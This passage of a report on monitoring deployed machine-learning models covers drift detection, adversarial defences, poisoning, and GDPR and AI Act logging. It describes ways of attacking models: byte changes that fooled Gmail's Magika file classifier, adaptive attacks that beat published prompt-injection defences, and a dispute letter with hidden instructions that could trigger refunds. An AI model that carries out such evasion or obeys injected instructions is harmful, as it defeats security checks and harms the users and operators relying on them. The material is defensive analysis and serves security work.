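| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The counts are averages over five runs on one dataset, so the limit of 200 cases is only a rough guide. The chi-square result explains much of the pattern. With 50 cases and ten bins, PSI averages 0.18 even without drift, and with 14 features it has 14 chances a day to exceed 0.2. This is not a problem for a bank with a million payments, but a small lender with 50 loan applications a day would learn nothing from the alarm.

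Singh's other conclusions are harder to accept. Singh claims that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it for every method and batch size. Singh also reports that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30. If any one of 14 independent features could trigger an alarm at the 5% level, there should have been false alarms on about half the days. The software probably required several features to change at once, in which case we can't infer much about the test itself from the low count.

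*DriftGuard* combines several detectors and reports drift only when enough of them agree, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. Its false-positive rate of 3.2% still causes about one needless retraining a month, which the paper describes as acceptable. Whether a bank would agree depends on what retraining costs, and each retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the training data.

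### How often models get worse

A reliable count of how many deployed models degrade is hard to find. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets and found that 91% of the model-dataset combinations got worse with age. This figure is widely quoted, but they simulated the ageing with historical data, and it includes small declines as well as serious ones.

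The performance of some medical models declines slowly. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a test in Hong Kong public hospitals, in which researchers trained a model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The 2008 version scored 0.852, the 2017 version scored 0.878, and the 2013 version scored highest at 0.881.

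*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports similar stability for models predicting kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. The models' scores averaged between 0.90 and 0.98 over the years, and each varied by half a percentage point or less. At one of the hospitals, the share of patients with kidney injury rose from 14.6% in 2018 to 17.6% in 2021, with little effect on the score.

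AUROC can miss a decline, though, because it measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. The model still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.88, and neither its six inputs nor the share of thirsty patients had changed significantly. But its predicted probabilities were too high on average and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58 (ideally 1). This may be concept drift that an input monitor would have missed. However, overfitting to the training data would also lower the slope, and 152 patients are too few to rule out a change in the inputs.

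A sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, supplied to many American hospitals failed more visibly. According to Samuel Finlayson and colleagues in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the pandemic were causing spurious alerts. Clinicians could notice the problem without a drift detector because they received the alerts themselves.

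The model had already been performing poorly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues examined more than 38,000 stays at the same hospital from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, well below the supplier's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. A drift monitor that used the hospital's first months of use as its reference would have missed this, because the model was inaccurate from the start and had not drifted. The hospital needed its own labels to detect the problem.

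### Whether an alarm means harm

Badea and colleagues tested whether drift alarms coincide with a loss of accuracy. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways (ten kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, at three strengths each) and gave the images to two existing classifiers. A monitor that applied a form of MMD to the classifiers' internal representations of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that applied it to their outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 trials.

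They then made six changes to the internal representations that mathematically could not affect any output. The monitor of internal representations raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none. Retraining the model in response to those alarms would have been wasted effort.

The size of the change in the representations was also a poor guide to the damage. Badea and colleagues measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Signals from the internal representations predicted this harm no better than a guess that every alteration did average harm. The average change in the output probabilities did better, with less than half the error of that guess. When the researchers measured harm by the loss of AUROC instead, the internal signals were the better predictors. An organisation therefore has to decide which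 kind of error matters to it before choosing a monitor.

These alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell below the study's own minimum accuracy. In a repeat with two better models, the internal monitor raised alarms in 57 of 60 cases and for all six harmless changes. Real events can also change the images without affecting accuracy much. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used X-rays from around the arrival of COVID-19 and found that a model's performance did not reliably show whether its inputs had drifted.

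*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts deaths within two weeks. Its monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, without labels. The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. It also detected none over the pandemic as a whole, but a moving 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

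Subasri and colleagues chose situations in which they expected harm, so their results don't show how many alarms a hospital would get on ordinary days. They also report that updating the model after alarms raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. That gain is hard to believe, because guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The updates worked best with data from the previous 60 days, partly because that window allowed for late labels. A hospital can detect a shift without labels, but it has to wait for them before retraining.

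### Language models bought as a service

The methods described so far require a company to know what data its model was trained on and to mark each answer right or wrong. A company that buys access to a language model usually can do neither. A bank that uses one to summarise customers' dispute letters can use the letters and summaries from its first months as its reference window. It can then tell whether the letters have changed since, but not whether they resemble the text the supplier used to train the model.

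The bank also has to convert free text into numbers before testing it for drift. It can record the length of each summary, the share of requests that the model refuses, and whether each answer has the required format. It can also convert the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and use MMD to compare these. These measurements don't show whether a summary is correct, and the X-ray results are a reason to interpret a shift in embeddings cautiously. Rao and colleagues add that generative models can give different outputs for the same input, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of drift.

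The bank's staff would have to check about 820 summaries to notice a rise in errors from 5% to 7%, which would take 137 hours at ten minutes each. A second language model could check them much faster, but if its supplier changed it, the measured error rate might change even if the summaries were no better or worse.

When the supplier changes the model itself, f changes while the letters and the correct summaries stay the same. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, now long out of date, on the same tasks. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. A person would delete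 the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would fail.

Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed but its abilities had not necessarily declined. This is a fair point, but a change in behavior alone can stop a company's software from working.

Changes of this sort are easier to detect than concept drift. The company can send the same prompts every day and, because it already knows the correct answers, it doesn't have to wait for labels. Since neither the prompts nor the correct answers change, a fall in accuracy must come from the supplier's side or from chance. The sample still has to be large enough. When Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected only 0.8% of requests, on average about seven of 820 test prompts would have been misrouted, and many of those would still have got good answers. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, about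 131 would have been misrouted.

Suppliers often let customers stay on a particular version of a model. This protects them from upgrades until the supplier retires that version, but not from faults in the servers that run it. The bank can't use fixed prompts to detect that customers have begun to write about a new kind of dispute, so it would also have to keep reading some current letters.

### Feeding predictions and labels to service monitoring

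Ordinary service monitoring can chart a model's statistics and raise an alarm when they cross set limits, if someone supplies the numbers. For each payment, the bank would record an identifier, the inputs, the score, the decision and the model version. A scheduled program could then calculate the approval rate, the share of missing values and the PSI of each feature, and send these to the dashboard along with the response times.

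The bank would probably benefit first from catching broken data. If a software update blanked out the merchant's country in every payment, a chart of missing values would show it within minutes, and the engineers could repair the feed the same day. The program that calculates the PSI would have to handle empty bins separately, because the formula gives infinity when a bin that used to contain payments is now empty, or when one that used to be empty now contains payments.

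Labels are harder to add. When a chargeback arrives, a program has to find the original payment and count the error on the day of the purchase, perhaps six weeks earlier. Many monitoring databases are designed to receive data in chronological order and keep the details for only a few weeks. The bank could match chargebacks to payments in an ordinary database and send only the resulting error rates to the dashboard. DDM and CUSUM would then require a few more lines of arithmetic. If the bank normally misses 1,000 frauds a day, the gift-card wave would raise the figure to 1,380, enough to trigger any reasonable alarm, and a breakdown by type of purchase would show where the increase came from.

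The chargebacks would arrive as late as before, and the dashboard would have no labels for refused payments. The bank could get some of those labels by approving a small random share of the payments it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the fraud among them.

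## Whether any tool can stop adversarial attacks

A chart of missed fraud can show the bank that its model is making more mistakes, but it doesn't stop a thief from causing them. Companies' existing controls stop some attacks on models and slow others. Defences designed for AI do better against a few narrow kinds of attack, but they usually reduce accuracy or add computing time.

### Fixed patterns and valid-looking inputs

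A signature is a pattern that a security tool searches for, such as a sequence of characters in a web request. Signatures work when harmful inputs share a feature that harmless ones lack. SQL injection nearly meets this condition, because few customers have reason to type database commands into an address form.

Even so, good patterns are hard to write. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2025) explains that a pattern is often so loose that it floods analysts with false alarms, or so narrow that it misses variants of the attack. In the paper's example, an engineer tightens a rule to exclude one harmless command, and the rule then misses another version of the attack it was written for.

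The thief who tested the bank's fraud model poses a worse problem. He succeeded with a €300 purchase in the afternoon, and a rule that blocked it would also block thousands of honest customers who make the same kind of purchase.

Input validation checks that an input obeys the rules for its type, for instance that a payment has a positive amount and a real country code. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with full knowledge of a model that predicts loan defaults. In one test, the attacker ignored the rules for a valid loan record, and a check then discarded the invalid records. On average, only 3.7 altered records passed the check and changed the model's prediction. In another test, the attacker obeyed the rules from the start and altered only fields that a borrower controls. The average rose to 2,832, although the allowed size of the changes was the same.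 A company that tested its validation only against attackers who ignore the rules would therefore overestimate its protection.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a cruder check. If a number is more than three standard deviations from its average, the check moves it back to that limit. They found this unreliable, and it would not have changed the thief's €300.

Their result on online card payment data is more encouraging, because the valid attacks largely depended on fields that a real attacker could not change. A thief cannot change a cardholder's history, so a model that gives more weight to history is probably harder to fool.

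### What ordinary controls contribute

Rate limits help against attacks that need many queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that attackers who see only a model's final decisions can need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. If a company allows each account 100 queries a day, 20,000 queries would take one account 200 days. Someone with 200 accounts could send them all in one day, so the limit works only if the company also makes it hard for one person to open many accounts.

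A company can also round the probabilities its model returns or add noise to them. Attackers who see exact probabilities can learn from tiny changes in them, and Lee and colleagues consider this easy to disrupt with either method.

Access control and encryption protect the model file from theft. An attacker who has a copy can practise attacks on it without sending the bank any queries, so keeping the file secret makes the model harder to fool. The same controls keep intruders away from the training data.

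Provenance checks record where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. They can expose records that an intruder altered in storage. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, the bank can also find that supplier's records and retrain the model without them. The fraud ring that poisons the model with real, fully paid purchases would pass these checks, because the purchase records are genuine and unaltered.

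Limiting what a model may decide works even after an attacker has fooled it. The bank could require a confirmation code for any purchase above €500 from a new device, regardless of the model's score. The thief might still get €300, but changing the time of purchase would not be enough to get the €900 phone.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence designed for machine learning. During training, a program attacks the model and the engineers teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. In symbols, they look for model parameters θ that minimise

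average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

Here δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed, and L measures how wrong the prediction is. The attack searches for the inner maximum. If this takes ten steps per example, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, but the finished model runs at normal speed.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand an attack. It makes the model resist the kinds of altered input used in training. Engineers then measure how well the model resists a standard set of attacks, but a better attack may do more damage than those in the set.

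*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 75.3% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. Across four tests, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design. Bunzel criticises papers on robust models for rarely reporting this loss, which a company needs to know before it buys one.

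Models that use tabular data are not much safer than those that use images. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that tabular models are vulnerable to evasion, and that new general-purpose ones are mostly more vulnerable than the best conventional ones. Adversarial training was the strongest defence in tests by Zeng and colleagues, but they applied it only to neural networks. Their main attack and this form of training do not work on the collections of decision trees that many fraud systems use.

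### Certified robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change smaller than a radius r can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Randomised smoothing can produce such certificates for almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. A small change to the input barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote by much. If p₁ is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share and p₂ a cautious estimate of the runner-up's, then

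r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With two possible answers and σ = 0.5, a winning share of 61% gives a radius of 0.14, and a share of 90% gives 0.64.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 2,000 model runs per image, smoothing certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, but about one in five of those certified images was misclassified, so only 56.1% of all images were both certified and correctly classified.

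The radius is also very small. It measures the total distance between the original and altered images, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.14 could change one colour value in one pixel by 36 of 255 levels, or all 150,000 values in a typical image by less than a tenth of a level each. A sticker on a road sign changes the image far more than this.

Another method builds the network so that its output can never change faster than a known rate K as the input changes. If the sign of the output f(x) gives the answer, no change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse it. Computing this limit takes one run of the model. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. The table compares its results with those of adversarial training.

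| Defence and images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, most robust model | Each colour value by 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3%, measured |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet, average of 30 models | Each colour value by 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7%, measured |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | Total distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7%, guaranteed |
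| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Total distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2%, guaranteed |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | Total distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4%, guaranteed |

LipNeXt scores higher on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training (81.7% against 75.3%), but its guarantee covers much smaller changes to the image. The adversarial training figure allows every colour value to change by eight levels, which adds up to a total distance of about 1.7, twelve times the distance LipNeXt's guarantee covers. On ImageNet, the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy, since the best ordinary model gets 91% of unaltered images right.

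Smoothing instead requires a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 runs each took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. At 2,000 runs per payment, the bank would need two billion runs a day. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a method that needs only 51 runs per image, but its guarantee holds on average over many inputs rather than for every certified input. In their test, they allowed attacks to succeed unnoticed on up to 5% of inputs. An average guarantee offers little protection if attackers can choose the inputs on which the method fails.

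Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* to how researchers present certificates. A certificate applies to the input the model received, which an attacker may already have altered. In that case, the certificate protects the wrong answer. A model that always gives the same answer also earns a certificate for every input, so the bank's fraud model would be perfectly robust if it approved every payment.

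The usual certificates also cover only small changes to an input, so they don't cover rotated images, poisoned training data or stolen models. The thief's switch from a €900 purchase at night to a €300 purchase in the afternoon is too large as well. A radius wide enough to cover it would require the model to classify both purchases the same way, even though their risks differ.

### Detectors and query monitoring

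A company can add a program that looks for attacks instead of making the model more robust. An input detector examines each input separately. One kind flags inputs for which the model scores two answers almost equally, since attackers tend to search along the boundary between answers. The bank's rule about scores just under 0.9 works similarly. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker whose inputs are near the boundary has probably almost succeeded already.

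Query monitoring compares each input with earlier ones, which can reveal an attacker who sends many similar queries while adjusting an image a little at a time. Harmless queries can also be similar, such as successive frames from a security camera filming an empty corridor. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether the model's successive outputs depend on each other. They should if someone chose each query based on the last answer, but not if the queries are frames from the camera.

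In experiments on standard attacks, this monitor detected every attack, with false alarms in at most 6% of harmless cases. An earlier method detected 97%, with 42% false alarms. The monitor requires the company to keep recent queries for comparison and adds a modest amount of computing time. It gives no guarantee, and attackers can weaken monitors that check each account separately by spreading their queries over several accounts. It would also have little evidence of an attack at the bank, where a thief needs only a few attempts and thousands of honest customers pay the same €9.99 subscription.

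### When attacks are rare

Axelsson's base-rate problem applies to all of these detectors. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of the alerts are genuine.

In general, if q is the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of these that the detector catches, and w the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

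share of alerts that are real = q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·w)

The false-alarm rate w matters most. Raising the detection rate t to 100% would add only five genuine alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce w to about one in 10,500. With the original detector, reviewing every alert for five minutes would take about 105 full-time staff.

Ordinary fraud is easier to find because it is more common. In one dataset that Zeng and colleagues used, 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent. If a detector had the same error rates there, about one in seven of its alerts would be correct.

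A company can put a second detector behind the first. If the two made mistakes independently, 190 alerts would remain, of which 90 would be real. In practice, two programs that examine the same data tend to be wrong about the same requests, so the improvement would be smaller. Momeni and colleagues describe such a system for detecting intrusions, in which a deliberately loose rule picks out suspicious events and a model then scores them. It reduces as many as 250 billion logged events a day to a handful of cases for staff to investigate. But Momeni and colleagues set the threshold to match the number of cases staff can handle, so the small number of alerts does not show how many attacks got through.

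How much trouble a false alarm causes also depends on how the bank responds. If the bank asked for a confirmation code instead of sending each alert to an analyst, 1% of honest customers would face an extra step, which many banks would accept.

### The Gmail malware study

Most research on these defences concerns models in isolation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) examines a model inside a working security product, Gmail's attachment scanning system.

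Gmail first compares a file with signatures of known malware. A model called Magika then helps to identify the file's type from 1,536 of its bytes, so that Gmail can send it to a scanner for that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't recognise the malware in it. Google had open-sourced Magika, and Gmail ran the same version, so an attacker could test attacks on an exact copy.

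The researchers used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they could change any byte, changing five was enough to fool the model on 90% of files. For seven common formats, they then made only changes that left the file working, and needed 13 bytes to reach the same success rate. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and it arrived.

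That last test shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. The file also had to get past checks other than Magika, and the changes this required could make some recipients less likely to open it.

The researchers then tested defences. Retraining Magika privately, so that attackers no longer had the exact model, reduced the success rate of ten-byte changes to 35%. Simulated attackers reversed much of that reduction by training several substitute models. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but it made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% after training against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% after training against fifteen-byte changes.

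One defense uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. A single round disrupts attacks built on a copy of the model without the key, but it leaves enough of the pattern for the model with the key to learn from. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

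Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the whole system, or with enough queries to the live one, could still succeed. The designers of the fix also tested it, so the results call for some caution. Still, the fix turns part of a hard machine-learning problem into one of keeping a key secret, which corporate IT departments have long experience doing.

### Prompt injection and limiting the damage

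Defences for language models have a worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A supplier's test against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop attacks adapted to it.

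In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the customer's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whether its operator or a stranger wrote it. David C advises companies to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to reconsider using a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

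He has little faith in filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends setting fixed limits outside the model on what the system can do. When a model reads text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than that stranger. If the model that reads the bank's dispute letters can also issue refunds, a letter with hidden instructions may trigger a refund. The bank could instead leave refunds to a separate program that checks the payment record and never reads the letter. If the model can then only write a summary for an employee, the letter can at worst make that summary misleading.

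This is an ordinary least-privilege rule that existing access controls can enforce. Existing logs can help too. David C suggests recording the model's inputs, outputs and use of other software, since attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts may reveal them.

He also supports partial measures, such as marking outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it. Supporters of such measures argue that security rarely stops every attack and that raising the attacker's costs is often enough. Suppose stolen card details cost a thief €20 per attempt and he can resell the goods for €200. If 25% of attempts succeed, he makes €30 per attempt on average. If a defence lowers the success rate to 5%, he loses €10 per attempt on average, even though some attempts still succeed.

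The argument is weaker when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each injected instruction has a 1% chance of working and an attacker sends 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. For a system that reads email from strangers, limiting what the model is allowed to do matters more than improving the filter.

### Whether attackers use these methods

Many of the attacks in this research use gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) that criminals seldom use them. A common explanation is that criminals have easier options, such as trying random variations until one succeeds. The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe support this explanation, since the attackers used masks and cropped images. The thief in the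 bank case also used a method that required no mathematics.

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues accept that very few gradient attacks on working products are known. They present Magika as an exception, because its code was public and changing a few bytes was easier than hiding malware from a specialist scanner. The true number of attacks may be higher, since a successful evasion can look like an ordinary model error.

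For most companies, the debate affects the order of work more than the choice of defences. Limits on purchases and on a model's privileges work against both crude and sophisticated attackers. A company that has not tested its model against simple trial and error has little reason to start with certificates.

### Drift, retraining and poisoned data

The same drift alarm can have several causes, and automatic retraining treats them all alike.

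| Cause of the alarm | Likely clue | Effect of automatic retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Customers change their habits | Changes spread over many accounts and shops | Helps, once correct labels have arrived |
| A data feed breaks | Sudden blanks or impossible values | Teaches the model to expect the fault |
| A thief finds a gap in the model | New errors that all make money for somebody | Closes the gap if the labels are correct, until the thief finds another |
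| Somebody poisons the training data | Unusual growth in one kind of case before the last retraining | Absorbs more of the poisoned data |

Retraining can go wrong even when nobody deliberately poisons the data. Suppose the wave of gift-card fraud has lasted 60 days, and the bank retrains on those 60 days, counting every payment without a chargeback as honest. Chargebacks take six weeks, so the 16,800 fraudulent purchases from the last 42 days are labeled honest. As a result, only 0.6% of gift-card purchases in the training data are labeled fraudulent, when the true figure is about 2%. The bank can avoid this by training only on payments that are at least six weeks old, but the model then can't learn from the most recent six weeks of fraud.

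Poisoning is easiest where data are scarce. If the training data contain 500 purchases of some unusual kind, 25 of them fraudulent, adding 2,000 honest ones lowers the apparent fraud rate from 5% to 1%. A fraud ring would have to make nearly five million purchases to achieve the same reduction for gift cards. Two thousand purchases among the bank's 60 million payments would not noticeably change any overall measure of drift, so the bank would have to watch the growth of each small category separately.

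Drift also weakens defences. The less computationally demanding certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues are valid only if new inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the sample used to set them up. Momeni and colleagues regularly retrain their intrusion detector on cases that analysts have investigated, so that it keeps up with changing networks. This is safer than retraining on unchecked incoming data, because a person has checked each label. But analysts see only the events that the detector scored highly, so this retraining cannot correct for attacks that it missed.

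The bank could run a similar check before each release. It would keep a set of old payments whose labels its investigators have verified, store the set where the retraining program cannot alter it, and require a person to approve any new model that does worse on it. A model that had correctly adapted to concept drift would sometimes fail this test too, since the right answers to old cases may have changed. The check would also miss a backdoor, because the verified payments are unlikely to contain the trigger.

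## Whether privacy rules and controls obstruct model monitoring

The bank keeps records of verified payments to test new models. These records are customers' personal data, as is almost everything else needed for monitoring, and a privacy officer may reasonably want the bank to delete the payment records. Critics can therefore claim that privacy controls obstruct model monitoring as well as failing to provide it.

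Some evidence suggests that privacy rules and controls obstruct model monitoring. Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations slowed its search for the faults of August 2025. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops wanted to judge a system's reliability from its logs and asked, "how do we do that in a privacy preserving manner?" They also cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

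*Engineering Data Protection for AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) urges companies to collect less data and to track their data through every stage of an AI system. It doesn't discuss what to do when tracking requires records that a company would otherwise delete.

### The fraud monitor, field by field

Suppose the bank's privacy team deletes entries in the fraud model's log after 30 days, masks card numbers, groups merchants into broad categories and encrypts cardholders' histories with a key that the monitoring staff don't have.

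| Field | Use in monitoring | Effect of the strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | Linking attempts with the same card | Only the last four digits remain, and about 100 of a day's million payments share any given ending |
| Amount, country, hour | Drift measures such as the PSI | Available for 30 days |
| Merchant | Finding where fraud is rising | Gift cards disappear into "online retail" |
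| Device | Linking attempts with different cards | Missing, because the team treats it as an identifier |
| Recent habits | Running old payments through a new model | Unreadable without the key |
| Score | Noticing a series such as 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86 | Gone before the chargeback arrives |
| Label | Counting errors | Held by the disputes department, whose files monitoring staff may not search |
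| Ethnicity, religion, health | Comparing error rates between groups | Never collected |

The 30-day retention limit obstructs monitoring the most. Chargebacks take six weeks, so the bank has deleted each score by the time it learns that the score was wrong.

But accounting and anti-money-laundering rules require the bank to keep records of the payments themselves for years. An approved payment that is later charged back is a missed fraud, whatever its score was. The bank could therefore count missed frauds from its ledger, see them rise from 1,000 to 1,380 a day, and trace the rise to gift cards. But it would lose the record of the thief's falling scores and could not test a new model on the exact inputs the old one received.

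Masking does not always obstruct monitoring either. The PSI depends only on the share of payments in each bin, so it stays the same if the bank replaces each merchant type with its own random code and uses that code consistently. Random codes would not work for payment amounts, because nobody could tell which amounts were close together.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires the personal data a company processes to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing, a rule known as data minimisation. It also lets companies keep data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require. Article 25 requires companies to build such limits into their systems and default settings, including how much data they collect, how long they store it and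 who can access it.

None of these articles sets a limit in days. How long the bank needs to keep a score depends on its stated purposes, so it matters whether monitoring is one of them. If the only stated purpose is to approve or refuse payments, the bank no longer needs the score a second after the decision. If the bank also states that it checks whether those decisions were right, it needs the score until the chargeback arrives.

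Article 5 also bars using data in ways that are incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. But checking a fraud decision is closely related to making one, and a GDPR recital counts processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. The bank could probably justify keeping a short list of fields for 90 days, but it would struggle to justify keeping every field forever in case an analyst wanted it.

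The 30-day limit in the example is therefore the bank's own choice. A privacy team that doesn't know how long chargebacks take has no reason to choose 90 days, so telling the team could remove this obstacle too.

### Integrity and resilience in Article 32

Data-protection law covers the integrity and availability of personal data as well as its secrecy. *Article 32 Security of processing*, in the UK's copy of the GDPR, lists appropriate measures that include encryption, the ability to ensure "ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience", and the ability to restore data after an incident. It also requires regular testing of these measures. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Integrity and Confidentiality (Article 5(1)(f) GDPR)*, adds that the underlying principle covers accidental loss, for example through operator error or hardware failure. If an intruder altered the bank's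 training data, the bank could have a problem under Article 32 even if nobody had copied any records.

It is less clear whether the article covers model failures. Integrity again means that nothing has been changed without authorisation, and neither the thief nor customers with new habits alter the bank's files. "Resilience" is broader, and the GDPR doesn't define it, so a lawyer could argue that a system isn't resilient if a thief can manipulate it with four purchases.

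Article 5 of the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. This seems closer to drift, but a fraud score of 0.02 is an estimate, which isn't necessarily inaccurate if the purchase turns out to be fraudulent. The EU's AI Act addresses attacks more directly, since its robustness rules for high-risk systems explicitly mention poisoning and evasion.

### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires companies to keep some of the records that strict privacy settings would remove. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text after the July 2026 changes, which did not alter the main logging duties. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose,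 and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The bank's fraud model is probably exempt, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's draft guidelines have no matching exception for systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank could therefore be legally required to log its credit model but not its fraud model, even though the fraud model has more adversaries.

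The duties also take effect late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most systems in the first group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

A compliant log might still not be enough to detect drift. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the input that produced a match. For a credit model, it requires the log to record events relevant to risks and monitoring but doesn't specify any fields. An automatically generated log also won't contain labels, such as whether each borrower defaulted. If loans take up to a year to go wrong, a lender that deletes its log after six months has nothing left to compare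 with the later defaults. The requirement to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably obliges the lender to keep them longer.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

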